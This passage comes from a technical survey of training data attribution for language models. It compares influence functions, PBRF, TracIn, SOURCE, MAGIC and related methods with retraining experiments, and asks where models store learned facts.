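Wang and colleagues found that this improved agreement with retrained models, especially for networks designed for images. They also found that directions of low curvature are essential for good estimates. Damping affects these directions most, so the choice of $\lambda$ can affect the quality of the estimates, even though $\lambda$ also serves as a mathematical convenience.

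Two other papers from 2025 examine which parameters to include. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* tested EK-FAC on a very small language model. Attention weights made up 25 per cent of the parameters analysed but contributed only 14.5 per cent of the total influence. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper treats this loss as insubstantial, but it's large enough to suggest that Grosse and colleagues missed something by omitting attention.

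*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the parameters but learns a weight for each group. The method starts with the rankings from an existing method, treats the top few examples as provisionally correct, and adjusts the weights to make those examples stand out more. It then updates the ranking with the new weights and repeats the procedure. In an image generator, gradients from some parts of the network were much better than others at predicting the effects of changing the training data. The best part also depended on whether the researchers were tracing a picture's subject, style or background. These results show which gradients are informative about the training data, but they don't establish that the same parts of the network store the subject or style.

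### Dividing a score among the weights

The influence score is a sum over weights. Each term multiplies the estimated change in one weight by the probe's sensitivity to that weight. The largest terms don't necessarily show where the model stores the fact.

There is more than one way to divide the same total among the weights. In the two-weight example above, the text pushed only on the first weight, and the estimated change was $(2\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. Suppose the probe depends only on the second weight, with a gradient of $(0, 1)$. The behavioural effect is then $-\epsilon$, and all of it comes from the second weight, through which the answer changed. Researchers usually apply $H^{-1}$ to the probe's gradient first instead, and then multiply by the text's gradient, because they can reuse the first result for every training text. The total is still $-\epsilon$, but all of it now comes from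 the first weight, the one the text pushed.

The ambiguity disappears if there is no curvature between the weights in question. EK-FAC assumes exactly this for different layers, so the score splits cleanly into one term per layer:

$$-\epsilon \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\ell f^\top (\hat{G}_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1} \nabla_\ell L.$$

Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the part of the gradient for layer $\ell$, and $\hat{G}_\ell$ is the EK-FAC approximation for that layer. The split by layer is only a rough guide, because it depends on an assumption that real networks don't satisfy.

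Influence scores could also overlook weights that recall needs but that the text would not change, even if every calculation were exact, because such weights add nothing to the sum over estimated changes. Attention weights may be an example, since Nief and colleagues found that a model can recall a fact using attention weights from a model that never saw the fact.

### Influence by layer

Grosse and colleagues divided the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model into nine blocks and averaged the influence in each block over 50 prompts, using the 500 highest-scoring sequences for each prompt. The influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that examining the last layer alone misses most of what an image classifier memorises.

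For individual prompts, the influence was spread less evenly across the layers. It was concentrated in the upper layers for simple factual completions, such as the one about inflation, and for famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For mathematics, programming and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. The 810-million-parameter model had a roughly similar but less consistent pattern.

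They also took the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for some prompts and reranked them using only a third of the layers at a time. For the inflation prompt, the top sequences for the upper and lower layers both contained "Consumer Price Index", the words that complete the sentence. The top sequence for the middle layers didn't contain the phrase, but discussed other economic indicators such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit.

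Grosse and colleagues think this fits earlier claims that language models store knowledge in their middle layers. That reading seems doubtful to me, since the influence for simple facts was mostly in the upper layers.

The upper-layer scores may also partly reflect wording. Any text that makes the model more likely to produce the words "Consumer Price Index" will have similar gradients near the output, whether or not it says what the index measures.

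An experiment on word order supports this suspicion. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored sentences as if they had been training data. Sentences that put the office before the name had consistently high influence on the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that put the name first had much lower influence, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

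Their explanation is that the model processes words it has already read from the lower layers upwards, but needs the upper layers to predict the next word. A sentence that begins with Pfaff's name would therefore change different weights from one that ends with it. If this is right, a fact may be stored in more than one place, even within the feed-forward layers. Grosse and colleagues add that the scores describe only small changes around the final weights, so a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two orders.

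### From one component back to the data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reverse the usual question. They choose a component of the model first, and then look for the training text that shaped it. Their formula uses only that component's parameters, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and replaces the usual probe with a measure of how well the component does its job:

$$-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^\top\, \hat{H}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}.$$

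Chen and colleagues studied two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. To measure this, they gave the model random sequences with repeated blocks and recorded how strongly the head promoted the right token.

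The experiments used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, Chen and colleagues scored all the training text from the period when the heads formed, then repeated that part of training with the original seed and data order. In some runs they removed the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, by ignoring their gradients. In others they duplicated them. Removal delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and duplication sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

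This is better evidence than scores alone, because Chen and colleagues changed the data and retrained. But the induction heads eventually reached similar strength with and without the removed samples, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples during one stretch of training. The top samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed, but many other texts could also lead the heads to form.

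Many of those samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated characters, which makes sense for heads that copy patterns from the prompt. These heads don't store facts, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find the text behind a stored fact. Adding text to strengthen the induction heads barely changed performance on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

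To apply the method to a fact, we would also need to know which parameters to put into $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, which is what we are trying to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score counts only the direct effect of a text on the chosen component, although a text can also change the component's behaviour by altering earlier parts of the network that feed into it.

### A different question from retraining

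The derivation assumed that the model had reached a unique minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined what happens when that assumption fails. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining begins from the original starting weights, while the estimate describes a small move from the finished ones.
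- Damping penalises any move away from the finished weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining to a minimum also includes the effect of further training.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Approximate methods for inverting the matrix introduce their own errors.

In the earlier example with four numbers, suppose training stopped early, at 4.5 instead of the mean of 5. Continuing without the number 8 would take the parameter to 4, a change of −0.5. But continuing with all four numbers would have raised it by 0.5, so deleting 8 made a difference of −1.

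Bae and colleagues measured the five parts in models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. For the neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the difference. The researchers argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and that these three parts aren't calculation errors.

They call the thing that the estimates do target the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of an example $z$ from a model with finished weights $\theta^s$, it is the set of weights that minimises

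$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon = 1/N$. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. In other words, the PBRF describes how to make the finished model worse at one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

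To compare the two targets, Bae and colleagues trained several networks to recognise handwritten digits, deleted single training images, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
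| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates clearly agree well with the PBRF. The two retraining columns are harder to interpret, because Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 images, one at a time, for each network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' argument that single deletions are mostly noise applies here, so the low correlations don't prove that the estimates are useless for predicting the average result of retraining.

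Later researchers have largely accepted the new interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a more realistic basis. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the PBRF but not against retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They leave open how well the PBRF captures training, and expect the scores to miss large reorganisations of a network, such as the formation of complex circuits.

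Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to learning how a fact affected a model, because that depends on the history of training. They also found that the straight-line approximation gets much worse as more examples are removed, which makes it less reliable for facts with many sources.

For the parameter effect, the PBRF's one advantage is that it keeps the weights close to the finished model's, so the kind of drift that separated Speck and Shepard's twin runs can't obscure the change. But the result is a minimal edit that would make the model worse at one text, and Hase and colleagues' experiments suggest that where an edit works is a poor guide to where the model stores a fact.

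## Estimates from the recorded course of training

An influence function is calculated from only the finished weights, so it gives a passage the same score whether it appeared in the first batch or the last. During training, however, each step changed the weights using a particular batch. Anyone who has the data order and enough checkpoints can estimate the effect each passage had at the time, without assuming that training reached a minimum. The record also shows which weights moved and when, so it may help find where a fact is stored.

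### Credit for each step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the simplest method of this kind. If a model trains on one passage at a time and someone measures its loss on a probe after every step, each passage gets credit for the fall in loss at the steps that used it. For example, if the loss goes from 2.00 to 1.90 on one passage and back up to 1.93 on the next, the first scores 0.10 and the second −0.03. Over the whole run, the scores add up exactly to the total fall in the probe's loss.

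Real batches contain many passages, and researchers usually choose the probe after training. So TracIn estimates the change from gradients. If the model reads passage $z$ in a batch of $b$ passages, $z$'s share of the movement in the weights is $-(\eta_t/b)\nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on the probe $p$ gives the approximate change in that loss. The score is the sum over all the batches $B_t$ that contained $z$, with the sign reversed so that helpful passages score above zero:

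$$\text{TracIn}(z, p) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla L(p, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

The formula needs the weights at every step, but researchers rarely save them all, so they compute both gradients at a handful of checkpoints and assume that the model read every passage once between each checkpoint and the next. The results depend on which checkpoints they choose. For the digit network, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become tiny once the loss has flattened out. In an image classifier with deliberately mislabelled training data, an early checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer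 and frogs, and a later one exposed more of the mislabelled trucks.

For facts that many documents state, TracIn has one clear advantage over leave-one-out tests, because it credits each sentence with the effect it had when the model trained on it. Garima and colleagues make this argument about near-copies. The earliest sentences will presumably get most of the credit, since the model had less left to learn from the later ones. But the score doesn't measure what would have happened without a given sentence. If the model hadn't trained on the first one, it would probably have learned the fact from the second.

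The checkpoint version can also give a high score to a text the model was never trained on. Garima and colleagues consider this a legitimate use, because the score then estimates the effect the text would have had at those checkpoints. Anyone tracing where a model learned a fact has to check separately that the text was in the training data.

### What happens after the step

TracIn stops following a passage once the step is over. To see what this leaves out, suppose that passage $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in one batch, at step $k$. With plain gradient descent, the weights after that step differ from those of the original run by $-\epsilon(\eta_k/b)\,g_k$, where $g_k$ is the passage's gradient. Both runs then train on the same batches, so each later step multiplies the difference by $I - \eta_t H_t$, as it did for the twin runs. After $T$ steps the difference is approximately

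$$-\epsilon\,\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

This is the estimated parameter effect, and multiplying it by the probe's gradient at the final weights gives the behavioural effect. If the passage appeared several times in training, the effects of the separate appearances add up. TracIn drops the whole product of matrices and uses the probe's gradient at step $k$ instead of at the final weights.

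The earlier model has one parameter and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on the number 8 moves $\theta$ from 5 to 5.3. A second run that skips this step stays at 5. The curvature is 1, so each later step on the same number in both runs multiplies the gap between them by $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, whatever that number is. After 20 such steps the gap is 0.036, or 12 per cent of the original 0.3. With $\theta$ itself as the probe, TracIn would still attribute the full 0.3 to the number 8.

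In a larger model the factor varies with the direction in the weights. In a very flat direction it might be 0.9999, so 39 per cent of a change would survive the 9,335 steps after the altered batch in Speck and Shepard's experiment. Where the curvature is negative, the change grows. TracIn's error therefore varies between passages. It overstates the influence of passages that changed the model in steep directions, where later training soon undoes the change.

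TracIn's scores still add up to the total change in loss, because batches that undo a passage's effect get negative scores. For Speck and Shepard's invented pianist, the passage would keep its positive score for the early improvement, and later text would get negative scores for the forgetting. These scores accurately describe how the loss changed during training, but they are a poor guide to how a model trained without the passage would differ.

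### Restoring the product approximately

Researchers call the full calculation unrolled differentiation. It usually requires storing the model's state at every step. For the GPT-2 runs, with 124 million weights and two running averages for each, that would take about 14 terabytes at 32 bits per number. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model previously used for the exact calculation had 300,000 parameters.

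Their own method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and makes two simplifying assumptions:

- Within a segment, the learning rate and the average gradient and curvature stay the same.
- The gradients and curvatures at different steps are statistically independent.

The product over a segment of $K$ steps then reduces to $\exp(-\eta K H)$, where $H$ is the average curvature. The passage's effect by the end of the segment in which the model read it is, up to sign and a factor of one over the size of the dataset,

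$$\big(I - \exp(-\eta K H)\big)\,H^{-1} g.$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, this multiplies the gradient by $(1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma})/\sigma$. An influence function with damping $\lambda$ multiplies it by $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$, and the two factors are close if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The table compares them for $K = 100$ steps at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, which gives $\lambda = 0.1$.

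| Curvature | SOURCE's factor | Factor with damping of 0.1 | Share left after another 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 99% |

An influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping term reflects how long the model trained. A short run makes little progress in flat directions, so a passage can't have moved the model far along them. Bae and colleagues see this as a second justification for influence functions, one that doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum.

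The last column matters if the passage appeared in an early segment, because SOURCE multiplies the effect by the share that survives each later segment. This makes SOURCE suitable for models trained in stages, such as on web text and then on a narrower collection. Influence functions cannot separate the stages. Bae and colleagues tested multi-stage training only on image classifiers, though they also applied SOURCE to a GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters, trained in a single stage.

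Most of the SOURCE experiments used six checkpoints and three segments. Computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so with six the method takes six times as much as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation. A faster version averages the weights within each segment, so its computation grows only with the number of segments. SOURCE doesn't need the exact step at which the model was trained on a passage, because it estimates the average effect over the different orders in which the data might have come. The estimate therefore describes a typical run from the same starting weights, and it could be quite inaccurate for a passage that arrived at an unusually sensitive point in training.

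### Restoring it exactly

MAGIC keeps the whole product and the actual order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom start from the end of training and work backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the probe at the final weights.
2. Go back one step. Using the batch from that step, work out how much a little extra weight on each of its passages would have changed the probe.
3. Convert the probe's sensitivity to the weights after the step into its sensitivity to the weights before it. This conversion supplies one factor of the product.
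4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each passage's contributions.

A single backward pass through the recorded training run gives the influence of every training passage on one probe. The calculation treats the optimizer's running averages as part of the model's state, so it also works for Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients.

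Saving every state would again take too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, explains that when the calculation needs an unsaved state, REPLAY goes to the last checkpoint before it and repeats the updates from there. Memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation, in practice, at three to five times that of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied it to models with up to two billion parameters.

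At the prices used earlier, running MAGIC for one probe would cost \$12 to \$20 for a GPT-2 run and \$60,000 to \$100,000 for the short run of a 7-billion-parameter model. A single altered run costs a third to a fifth as much, so retraining is cheaper if a researcher knows which documents to change and has the unaltered model. MAGIC is worth paying for when the documents are unknown, because one calculation scores all of them.

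MAGIC requires that the training run's randomness be fixed and that a small change in the weight of a passage have a smooth effect on the result. Many ordinary training procedures don't meet the second requirement. One remedy is to train the model for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the text used in those steps. The success of this remedy is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to disturbances at the very start of training.

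Even an exact gradient describes only small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were very accurate for small random deletions but less accurate for large ones. Facts that appear in many documents are a problem here, as they are for influence functions. Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning, with a GPT-2 model and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, which is much longer.

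Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the computation needed per probe. Gradients add, so one replay can give the influence on any weighted sum of probes. Someone who wants the average effect on a fact across six question formats needs one replay instead of six. Recovering a separate score for each probe from fewer replays than probes is harder. With 50 replays for 500 probes on a fine-tuned GPT-2-style model, they reached about 39 per cent of the accuracy of one replay per probe.

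Their method also differentiates forwards, from the start of training to the end. A forward pass begins with a chosen reweighting of the data and gives the resulting change in every final weight. They use this only as an intermediate step, but it is an estimate of the parameter effect. In principle, a researcher could put a little extra weight on every sentence that states a given fact and estimate, in a single pass, how every model weight would change. The result would presumably resemble the difference between twin runs, with changes spread over nearly every weight, so it would be no easier to interpret.

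### Recording gradients during training

All these methods recompute gradients that the training program already computed and discarded. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves them during training instead. Like EK-FAC, it treats a layer's incoming signals and error signals separately. It multiplies each by a small random matrix and stores a compressed version of the result. It also collects the statistics needed for an approximate curvature correction, so it needs no second pass over the data.

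Recording took little extra time in short fine-tuning runs with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. It added 2.6 per cent to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 10.7 per cent for the best configuration of an existing tool, LogIX. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.3 and 27.0 per cent. One of the lighter configurations stored 2 kilobytes per example. At that rate, the roughly 300 million documents that OPEN-1B was trained on would take about 600 gigabytes, which is practical, though Nautiyal didn't test a run of that kind.

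Traceprop records a passage's gradient when the model trains on it, so it leaves no gaps between checkpoints. Unlike MAGIC, it doesn't follow the resulting change in the weights through later training steps. In tests with planted backdoors and mislabelled examples, the gradient scores did no better than simpler measures such as the size of the gradient. Its random compression mixes the weights, as TRAK's does, but only within each layer, so one could compare layers but not individual weights.

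### Credit for each weight

The methods so far divide the change in a probe's loss among the training passages. One can also divide it among the weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call this Loss Change Allocation. At each step, weight $i$ receives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big),$$

its gradient times its movement. A negative number means that the movement lowered the loss. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which applies the method to translation models, uses this simple version. Lan and colleagues get more accurate results by evaluating the gradient at several points along each step.

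Suppose the probe's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a - 2b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights. Both start at zero, so the loss is 0.5. One training step then moves $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.125, a change of −0.375. At the start, the gradients for $a$ and $b$ are −1 and −2. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its weight gives credits of −0.1 for $a$ and −0.4 for $b$, which add up to −0.5 and overstate the change. Halfway through the step, the gradients are −0.75 and −1.5. The credits are then −0.075 for $a$ and −0.3 for $b$, which add up to the actual change of −0.375.

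This works with any optimizer because it uses the actual movement of the weights, however the optimizer produced it. For the same reason, the credits can't be used to identify which passages caused the movement. Lan and colleagues found whole layers whose movements raised the loss on balance, and suspect that these layers oscillate slightly out of step with the others.

The weights with the most credit are not necessarily where the model stores what it learned, because credit depends on the order in which the weights moved. In the same example, suppose $a$ moves first, from 0 to 0.5, and then $b$ moves from 0 to 0.25. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by 0.125, so $a$ gets three quarters of the credit. If $b$ moves first, $b$ gets three quarters, even though the final weights and the model's behavior are the same. A weight that did not move gets no credit, even if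 recall depends on it.

### Later work on language models

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) divide the change in loss among training passages and weights at once. They studied passages that Pythia models can recite, meaning that the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. Their formula assigns a share of every change in loss to each training passage, to the optimizer's momentum, and to weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). Each share is the product of three factors: how sensitive the recited passage's loss is to the weights, how far the update moved the weights, and how well the direction of the update agrees with that of the loss gradient.

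In the 1-billion-parameter model, a passage's own update aligned more closely with the direction that lowered its loss when the model had memorised the passage. The average cosine similarity was 0.3 to 0.4 for passages that occur more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for memorised passages that occur less often, and 0.18 for passages the model couldn't recite. Updates from other text worked against the frequent passages but hardly affected the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues think this is why some texts need so many repetitions. The product of matrices describes this fading, but TracIn's score for a single passage leaves it out.

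They also checked whether the weights with the most credit mattered in the finished model. Much of the credit went to the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. But when they set the weights with the most credit to zero, the model got worse at ordinary text as fast as it lost the memorised passages. They concluded that the embeddings' credit was a by-product of training. This is the most direct evidence that a weight can receive credit without storing anything in particular.

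The scores were more useful with the embeddings excluded. Setting a very small share of the remaining parameters to zero left the 1-billion-parameter model able to recite almost none of the memorised passages, with modest damage on other text. In models of up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation. If reciting so many unrelated passages depends on one head, that head is more likely part of a general mechanism for reciting text than the place where any of them is stored. The study also concerns exact wording, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model can express in many ways.

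*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) adapts the method to find out what a model learns and when. It splits the loss on each example along chosen directions in the weights and groups examples whose losses change together along the same direction. This may reveal sudden gains on a few examples, which the average loss can hide. But the results are groups of related examples, and a single fact might not form its own group.

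In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) score a passage without a probe, by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the run's final weights. In Pythia models, literary text tended to score well early in training and scientific and technical text later. Speck and Shepard found that gibberish and prose moved their models equally far, which is a reason to treat these scores with caution. Nishida and colleagues also cite research on tracing facts, which found that the most influential passages don't always state the fact, though this mismatch shrinks in larger models.

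### Gaps in the record

Few training runs leave a record as complete as these methods assume. Most of Pythia's 154 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Chang and colleagues found that much of what a model gains from one exposure to an invented fact can fade within that time, so the checkpoints may show neither the gain nor the loss. Nishida and colleagues compared the checkpoint estimate of their own score with the exact calculation in a 70-million-parameter model. The correlation was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 around step 10,000, and 0.95 around step 100,000. The estimates were least accurate early in training, when the weights change fastest. OPEN-1B's checkpoints are only 100 steps apart, which should help.

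Adaptive optimizers cause a second problem. TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Adam's running averages spread a passage's effect over later updates, and its rescaling makes that effect depend on the data the model was trained on earlier. Garima and colleagues recommend adjusting the formula for other optimizers, but the adjustment requires the optimizer state.

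Pythia's developers didn't release the optimizer state, so Eichin and colleagues had to leave out the momentum term and estimate the rescaling from other samples of the data. They also inserted the memorised passages into a simulated batch at each checkpoint, instead of searching for the steps at which the model had read them. Their scores therefore describe the effect a passage would have had at each stage. An outsider can't do any of these calculations for a closed model.

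### Finding the step but not the example

A more complete record may still not identify the responsible examples. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". It started with ten worked examples. Then, for the first 200 of 1,000 steps, about half of its responses could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal tested whether gradient scores could pick out the responses that had received the bonus.

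The table gives the share of correct picks when each method chose as many responses as had received the bonus.

| Method and steps searched | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn with checkpoints, all steps | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient alone, all steps | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| TracIn with checkpoints, early steps that changed the model | 0.472 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
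| Chance, early steps that changed the model | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Over the whole run, TracIn did more than four times better than chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. When the search covered only the early steps that had changed the model, TracIn did no better than chance. It had identified only the steps that trained the behaviour. This was partly unavoidable, because the program had saved one gradient per step, which all the responses in that step shared.

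Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using newly generated responses because the logs hadn't kept the original text. At this stage the model produced "QZXBT" most of the time, so it also assigned the highest probability to responses that contained it. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the direction of the gradient distinguished responses with "QZXBT" from those without it for two seeds but not for the third. A new set of responses from one of the two successful models gave a result close to chance.

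The bonus responses almost certainly caused the behaviour. In an earlier, very similar setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without them, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 with three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference. Retraining detected the effect clearly in a setting where the gradient scores failed, though it tested the bonus responses as a group and didn't have to pick them out from the other responses.

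The gradients worked better when Nautiyal looked only at the tokens that spelled out "QZXBT". For all three seeds, the gradient from those tokens had a cosine similarity between 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from real responses containing the word. With a target that put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was near or below zero. In a long response, the few tokens that matter contribute only a small part of the gradient. The same is probably true of a web page that mentions a capital city once, so someone tracing a fact may do better to score the sentence rather than the whole page.

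## How the estimates compare with actual retraining

Nautiyal's retraining runs showed an effect that the gradient scores did not show. That was one small experiment, but researchers have made similar comparisons for most of the methods in the last two sections. The results depend heavily on whether the test checks a prediction about retraining or only whether the top-ranked text is relevant.

### Five tests

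| Test | Procedure | Retrains without some of the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Remove one example at a time, retrain, and correlate the changes in output with the scores | Yes |
| Linear datamodeling score | Retrain on many random subsets and check whether the scores predict the outputs | Yes |
| Top-ranked removal | Delete the highest-scoring examples together, retrain, and see whether the model still gives the answer | Yes |
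| Tail-patch | Train the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measure the change in the answer's probability | No |
| Retrieval | Count how many of the highest-scoring documents state the fact | No |

Only the tests that retrain without some of the data are counterfactual tests.

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, along with TRAK. If $\tau_i$ is the score of training example $i$, the method's prediction for a model trained on the subset $S_j$ is the sum of the scores in that subset. For one probe $f$, the LDS over $m$ subsets is

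$$\rho\Big(\big\{f(A(S_j, s))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Suppose three examples have scores of 5, 2 and −1. The predictions for the three possible pairs are 7, 4 and 1. If the retrained models' outputs come in the same order, the LDS is 1, even if the sizes of the differences are quite wrong. Park and colleagues estimate that the test takes 100 to 500 retrained models. Like the regression of Ilyas and colleagues, it is a weak test for facts that many documents state.

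The tail-patch test takes much less compute, but it measures how further training on the same text would change the finished model. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early in training, training on that sentence again at the end may teach it nothing new. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mix of data are different interventions, so an estimate for one needn't hold for another.

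Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, checked the tail-patch test against retraining on four sentences generated by a small model trained on literary texts. Their own method had done well on the tail-patch test, and removing the examples it chose also raised the loss most after retraining. Four sentences are too few to establish whether the test generally agrees with retraining. Their version of the test also ignores the sign of the change, so a text that makes the sentence less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

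### Single examples and random subsets

*LoRIF*, which presents an influence function that stores highly compressed training gradients, has the most careful leave-one-out test. Its developers trained a GPT-2 model on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. Repeating this with 50 seeds took $50 \times (1 + 50) = 2{,}550$ runs. For each of 487 other passages, they averaged the change in loss over the seeds and compared the 50 averages, one for each removed passage, with the influence scores.

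The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, the method it builds on. The scores therefore partly predict the effect of deleting a single passage, but not well enough to rely on for any particular one. Even a perfect method would score below 1, because an average over 50 seeds still contains noise. If noise made up half the variation in the measured effects, the best possible correlation would be about 0.71. The setting was favourable, since each passage made up about a thousandth of the training data and was used three times in training.

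The developers also measured the LDS on a larger set of 232,585 passages, using random halves of the data. The table includes TrackStar, another influence method that compresses gradients. The times don't include the initial pass over the data.

| Method | LDS | Time to score 487 probes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
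| Product of gradients, no curvature correction | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of the model's internal signals | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

The curvature correction makes by far the biggest difference. Without it, the gradients predict almost nothing about retraining.

Deleting whole groups of passages gave much clearer results. For ten probe passages, the developers removed the highest-scoring training passages and retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so higher is worse. Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.87, removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1, and removing the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2. Removing either quarter shortened training by the same amount, so the shorter run can't explain why perplexity rose in one case and fell in the other.

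### Fifty facts and the examples behind them

Those probes were ordinary passages, but Park and colleagues ran a removal test on facts. They used the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, which consists of short encyclopedia extracts, each annotated with the facts it states. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.56 million extracts and chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

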